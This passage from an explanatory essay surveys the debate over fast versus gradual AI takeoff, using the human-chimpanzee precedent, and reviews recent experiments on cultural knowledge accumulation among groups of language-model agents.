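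Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, told Yudkowsky in a conversation that he had found the human precedent fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He then decided that a sharp cultural shift, which AI training would not repeat, had partly caused the human jump. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have other advantages, since developers could run more and more of an AI, whereas human brains do not scale up or link together.

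### The changing selection pressures argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over as the leading advocate of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

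Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already change the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because their brains are built much like ours but they have far less than a tenth of our impact.

His answer is the changing selection pressures argument. Chimpanzees evolved to succeed at being chimpanzees, which has little to do with technology, science or accumulating culture. There might have been simple changes that would have made them far better at all three but that natural selection did not strongly favour. When a species or its environment changes, a skill that mattered little can become valuable, sometimes quickly, and selection then begins to favour it. Selection also doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing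 on knowledge even when their group gains enormously. AI developers, by contrast, try to make systems useful throughout. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, they would probably make it early, while the system is still weak in other ways, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit from the beginning would never have left so many potential sales unmade.

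In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that the human case is evidence about how minds can be built, whatever evolution happened to be selecting for (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later handle nuclear engineering with some new mental techniques but no new biology. Evolution works by adding genes, and few genes separate humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concludes that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a huge range of abilities, and that AI developers might find a similar one. He grants that the path should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming for general ability, but sees no reason why that should make it smooth.

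Christiano can accept nearly all of this. His argument also requires that a simple, powerful change was available, since evolution could not otherwise have overlooked one. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether developers would find such a change early, while their systems were still weak, or late, when it would transform a system that was already strong. Culture also makes Yudkowsky's evidence harder to interpret. A small genetic change may have given humans wide abilities mostly by letting them accumulate knowledge over many generations. If so, the range of things people can do today doesn't show how much more general a single brain became.

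Using the human case to estimate how fast AI will progress is harder still. Alexander tries it, though he calls the comparison forced. If animal evolution began 500 million years ago and AI research in 1955, the seven million years between the chimpanzee line and modern humans correspond to about one year of AI history. A chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double the economy, so reaching human level a year later would count as a fast takeoff. But if the comparison starts at the origin of life, nearly four billion years ago, the year becomes about six weeks. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee analogy should not carry much weight.

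### Would developers overlook it too?

The fullest criticism of Christiano's argument is Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), which breaks it into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and Ngo put 50% on yes. The second is whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs, and he put 30% on yes. The argument needs both answers to be yes, and the chance of that would be 15% if the two were independent. Ngo stresses that neither question is easy to make precise, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

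On the first question, he weighs three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture:

| Main reason other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence |
|---|---|
| It is not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% |
| It would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% |
| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% |

The middle explanation fits Christiano's view best. A lone speaker gains nothing from language, and listeners may be deceived or fail to share information in return, so selection on individuals might not favour language even if it would benefit the group. Ngo points out, though, that other forms of altruism have evolved despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. The other two explanations make abrupt progress more likely in AI as well, because an ability could remain useless or out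 of reach until several others were in place. A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* went further than Ngo, arguing that if no simple change would have been enough, then human ancestors went through a sharp transition, and we should expect one as neural networks grow.

Ngo is more doubtful about the second question. He suspects that before anyone had seen an animal learn culturally, nobody would have predicted that chimpanzees had so much to gain from it. AI researchers have overlooked large ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. People building a modern AI system choose a training method and a goal, and an automatic optimiser does most of the detailed design in ways they only partly understand. If they reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, the optimiser can miss a valuable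 skill for much the same reason that evolution did.

As computing power grows, a discovery could have a larger effect if it comes later. If a new idea mainly replaces computation, steady growth in computing power smooths out the effect of irregular discoveries. But if it makes computation more productive, it produces a bigger jump when it arrives late, because there is more computing power for it to use. Ngo guessed that AI was moving from the first situation towards the second.

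He also offers a point in Christiano's favour. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but an AI that lacks one important ability can still do much of a job if people do the rest. Its economic value may therefore rise gradually even if the missing ability appears all at once.

### Was selection aiming at the take-off?

The earlier reply, that selection had been pushing human ancestors towards culture, works against anyone who thinks human abilities were a mere by-product of selection for something else. But Christiano agrees that selection eventually favoured culture. He claims that it started to do so late, and the bootstrapping problem in the simulation supports him, because selection favours copying only once solitary learners have built up something to copy. Anyone who makes this reply therefore largely concedes his point about human history. To refute him, a defender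 would need evidence that selection had favoured cultural ability just as strongly for a long time beforehand, with little result.

In the simulation, whether a population reached cumulative culture could also depend on whether it started out copying. A developer who understood this could deliberately start with copying, whereas natural selection has no foresight. AI developers already do something similar when they train systems on what people have written.

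A remaining difficulty for Christiano is that copying would at first have been just as worthless to a designer who cared only about usefulness. If some future AI ability is similarly worthless until others are in place, developers could pursue usefulness at every step and still see a sudden gain when the last of those is added. The human case makes such thresholds believable, but we cannot infer from it whether AI development has another one ahead.

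### What would count as a jump?

Christiano's test measures the economy, but Yudkowsky doubts that the important changes would show up there in time. He argued in 2021 that regulation and slow adoption could keep world output on trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass them. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little if approval and manufacturing still took months. The choice of measure can also make steady progress look sudden. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

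The same caution applies to AI progress in 2025 and 2026. A steep rise on one benchmark may be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, but it is not a fast takeoff by Christiano's. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go years ago without visibly affecting world output. World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so the debate remains unsettled on Christiano's terms.

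## Social learning among AI systems

If AI development followed the same order as human evolution, asocial learning would come first. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, copying became advantageous only after solitary learners had built up knowledge worth copying. AI developers might similarly begin with systems that learn moderately well by themselves, then add a separate ability to learn from other systems, perhaps by imitation or by moving parts of one trained model into another. Each system could then start from what the others had found, and progress would speed up sharply.

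The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that social learning is itself a product of culture. On this view, children develop the ability to imitate through contact with other people, using a sociable temperament, attention and a large working memory, rather than being born with a special ability to do it. Similarly, if developers improved an AI system's memory, attention and computing power, social learning would develop from these without a separate built-in ability. In 2019 both views implied that weak asocial learning was holding AI back, and that progress would become very fast once asocial learning passed some threshold.

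Language models developed in the opposite order. They began with social learning on a huge scale, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous stock of human writing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever worked. Systems trained this way had already mastered board games without human examples, but the method became a large part of training general-purpose models only in the mid-2020s. Solitary learning still had to come first, as in the simulation, but people had done it before the models were trained.

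Heyes's account fits language models better on the ingredients of social learning than on the order. Language models have no separate module for imitation. Developers use the same general procedure, which slightly adjusts a network's internal numbers, both to train a model to imitate text and to reinforce its successful attempts. This is weak evidence about children, but it suggests that AI developers can get a lot of social learning out of a general learner.

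### Is copying worth the cost?

Humans may need social learning only because large brains use a lot of energy and lives are short. Suppose that discovering one unit of knowledge takes one unit of effort. If effort rises in proportion to the amount learned, discovering 10 units takes 10 units of effort whether one system does it all or ten systems share the work, and the ten systems need further effort to copy from each other. If effort rises with the square of the amount learned, a single system needs 100 units of effort, while ten systems that discover one unit each need 10 in total, plus the effort of copying.

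Brains in the 2018 simulation have the second kind of cost. If AI has the first kind, developers should put all the learning into one big system that runs indefinitely. Copying from people would still save effort, but it could not by itself take AI beyond what people know. Scarcer hardware would not change the comparison, because it makes every unit of learning more expensive by the same factor.

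However, the quadratic example overstates the advantage of small brains. In the simulation, knowledge takes up brain space whether it is copied or discovered, so ten individuals with brains of size 1 can hold only one unit each. For all ten to know everything, each needs a brain of size 10, which raises the group's total resource use to 1,000. Copying saves the effort of discovery, but members still need room to store what they copy, unless they specialise and rely on one another. Human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years, and Henrich suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), that this may be because specialists now divide the knowledge between them.

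The computation an AI system needs may not grow linearly with how much it learns, either. Training a language model takes computation roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text it trains on. Developers often increase both together, and a model ten times larger with ten times the text needs about 100 times the computation. This matches the squared relationship in the simulation if the larger model has learned ten times as much, but nobody knows whether it has. Developers can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, which is impossible with a brain.

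Parallel work can also save time. Ten systems can find ten independent facts in the time one system takes to find one, even if they do no less work in total. They then have to share what they found, so parallel work needs some social learning even among identical copies. Parallel work helps much less when each discovery depends on the one before.

### Starting with the human stock

Chimpanzees have little culture to learn from, so they gain little from getting better at learning it, and because they learn it poorly, little culture accumulates. Language models never faced this problem, because the internet gave developers a reason from the beginning to improve how well models use human knowledge. The amount of that knowledge will stay roughly constant until AI systems add a lot to it themselves. On this argument, AI should improve fairly steadily as it gets better at using what people already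 know. This is a more specific version of Christiano's argument about changing selection pressures.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much culture sped up the accumulation of knowledge. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in an AI's general abilities, usually one that outruns the methods for keeping it safe.) A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Without culture, what it learns is lost at death, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than it does through genes. This estimate relies on a guess that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of genetic change.

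Pope argues that AI developers do not discard learning on that scale. They put most of their computation into one large training run rather than millions of short-lived learners. They train many new models from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering what they learned would therefore not produce anything like the human jump.

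Animals may pass on more of what they acquire during their lives than Pope assumes. Many pass things on outside their genes, including taught skills, useful microbes and beaver dams, so the change to human culture was probably not all-or-nothing. Human progress also sped up again with farming, long after culture had begun to accumulate. A single jump in how much each generation could pass on does not explain this later speedup.

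The best reply is about how humans came to have their knowledge in the first place. A comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also kept improving the longer it trained. Language models in 2023 could do very little of this kind of learning. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) calls this ability "autonomous learning". People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, so a system that acquired the ability could improve enormously without a larger network or more human text.

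Reinforcement learning has since given language models a good part of this ability, especially where a program can check the answers. Pope also accepts that takeoff could be fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but expects neither to be as abrupt as the human jump. Both routes look a lot like culture, since one generation improves what the next learns from or how it learns. Because AI systems start with human text, they can't repeat the step from almost no culture to some. But that starting point is a much weaker reason to expect smooth progress once AI systems produce most of the new knowledge themselves.

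### Do groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge?

Patel suggested to Henrich that AI might surpass humans at cultural learning as humans surpassed other primates. AI systems could copy everything they know instead of teaching it, exchange internal states instead of words, and multiply almost without limit. A company could duplicate its best engineering team a thousand times. Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain" (a connected population whose members share and recombine ideas), but said he had no strong opinions about how far it would go.

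Henrich worried about what such a population might lose. Many innovations began as copying mistakes. Others depend on chance meetings, and Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Pandemics, conflicts and bad weather force human groups to deal with new problems, while a uniform population of AI systems might meet too few surprises. A perfect copy of a successful team might also be badly suited to the world ten years later. He agreed that keeping many different variants could fix that.

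Henrich's worry about copying that is too good is compatible with the simulation he helped build, in which near-perfect copying made cumulative culture more likely. Pupils in the simulation could still surpass their teachers by luck, whereas duplicating a file prevents these chance improvements as well as losses.

Mistakes are useful only if something sorts the good ones from the bad. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran chains of ten generations with two language models of about 7 billion parameters each. Every generation started from the same base model and trained on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. The team measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without selection, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that another model rated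 best, on tests such as whether a reader could answer questions from them, sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not.

Selection matters just as much in POLIS, a system for training models in a group. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which first solved problems independently. A solution survived only if every other model accepted it. The models ranked the survivors for qualities such as clarity, stored the best in a shared memory and trained on them. Average scores on three mathematics tests and one science test rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. But models can also improve by training alone, on solutions they generate themselves or on other synthetic data, and the best of the methods for doing so already achieved much of that gain:

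| Model | Before training | Best isolated method | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

The group's advantage is therefore 2.9 to 6.5 points. Gemma3-4B started out strongest and still gained 5 points over the best isolated method, so the gains cannot come only from weak models copying a stronger one. However, the comparison did not hold computation equal. In POLIS, all the other models must check each solution, and extra checking might have helped a single model too. Zhuang leaves it to later research to determine which arrangement works best with a fixed amount of computation.

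When Zhuang had the four models learn from peers without the peer checks, their average dropped from 54.8 to 37.8, below the 41.5 they had averaged before any training.

A group can also give its weaker members skills they could not have invented. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other knew the remedies, and they had only 150 characters for messages in each round. Pairs using Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, kept writing something close to English and never succeeded. Pairs using Claude Sonnet 4.6 developed compressed codes, which they discussed between rounds.

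The researchers then put Llama in place of one member of a Sonnet pair. Llama could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. On average it did far worse than stronger newcomers, but it improved with more rounds to read, and some runs were fairly successful. Llama was rather like the bumblebees that learned to open a box from a trained demonstrator. The result does not show that a group can outdo one capable agent, since Sonnet had invented the code without Llama's help and remained Llama's partner. The experiment also did not test whether a series of newcomers would improve the code.

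*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, runs over many generations. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food and can have offspring. Each lives for at most 100 steps, and a run lasts up to 3,000. Agents can leave written notes, which others can read, revise or destroy. Afterwards, an AI model worked out which notes drew on earlier ones. In the standard version, the longest line of descent averaged 175 notes. In a version where agents could write notes but not read them, the lines stayed short.

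That is accumulation, but what accumulated may not have been adaptive knowledge. Populations that could not read notes lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 for those that could, perhaps because their agents had less to process. There were only five runs of each version, so the difference may be partly luck. The experiment also had no task score and no comparison with a solitary agent, so we can't tell whether the group knew anything that one agent could not have found alone with the same computation.

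*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, where an agent could score up to five marks per life. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents played one life each and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. Both conditions had the same amount of play but not the same amount of computation, because the single agent carried its whole history with it.

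All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. After eight lives, the chains had progressed only as far as a single agent does in two and a half to four lives, depending on the model. They lost 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience. But in the human experiment that Liu's design follows, chains of people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals. Knowledge of Liu's worlds may be harder to pass on, because the layout changed with every life and many rules took more than one life to work out.

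The notes lost information mostly because each was written on the basis of the previous one. Their length was a smaller problem, since the rules of every world fitted into 300 characters and agents that received such a summary nearly always did well. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note was correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses balance when notes contain about 56% of the facts, and the actual notes levelled off at about 50%. If a rule takes several lives to work out, no agent sees enough to recognise it, and each agent's evidence is lost when its life ends.

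Liu then let the note writers read the full record of every earlier life. In the ten worlds where each model had lost the most, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. When the players themselves were given the full record, a chain did about as well as a single agent. Astra's chain did better by 0.49 marks, though the margin of error barely excludes zero. This result is the only sign in these experiments that a group might beat one agent with the same amount of practice.

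Liu's results also weaken the claim that AI does not need social learning because it does not age and die. An agent can only work with a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long task it eventually has to hand over to a successor, even if that successor is the same model. However, AI developers can keep the full record for each new agent to consult before writing the next summary, whereas the Polar Inuit could not look up how their grandparents had built kayaks.
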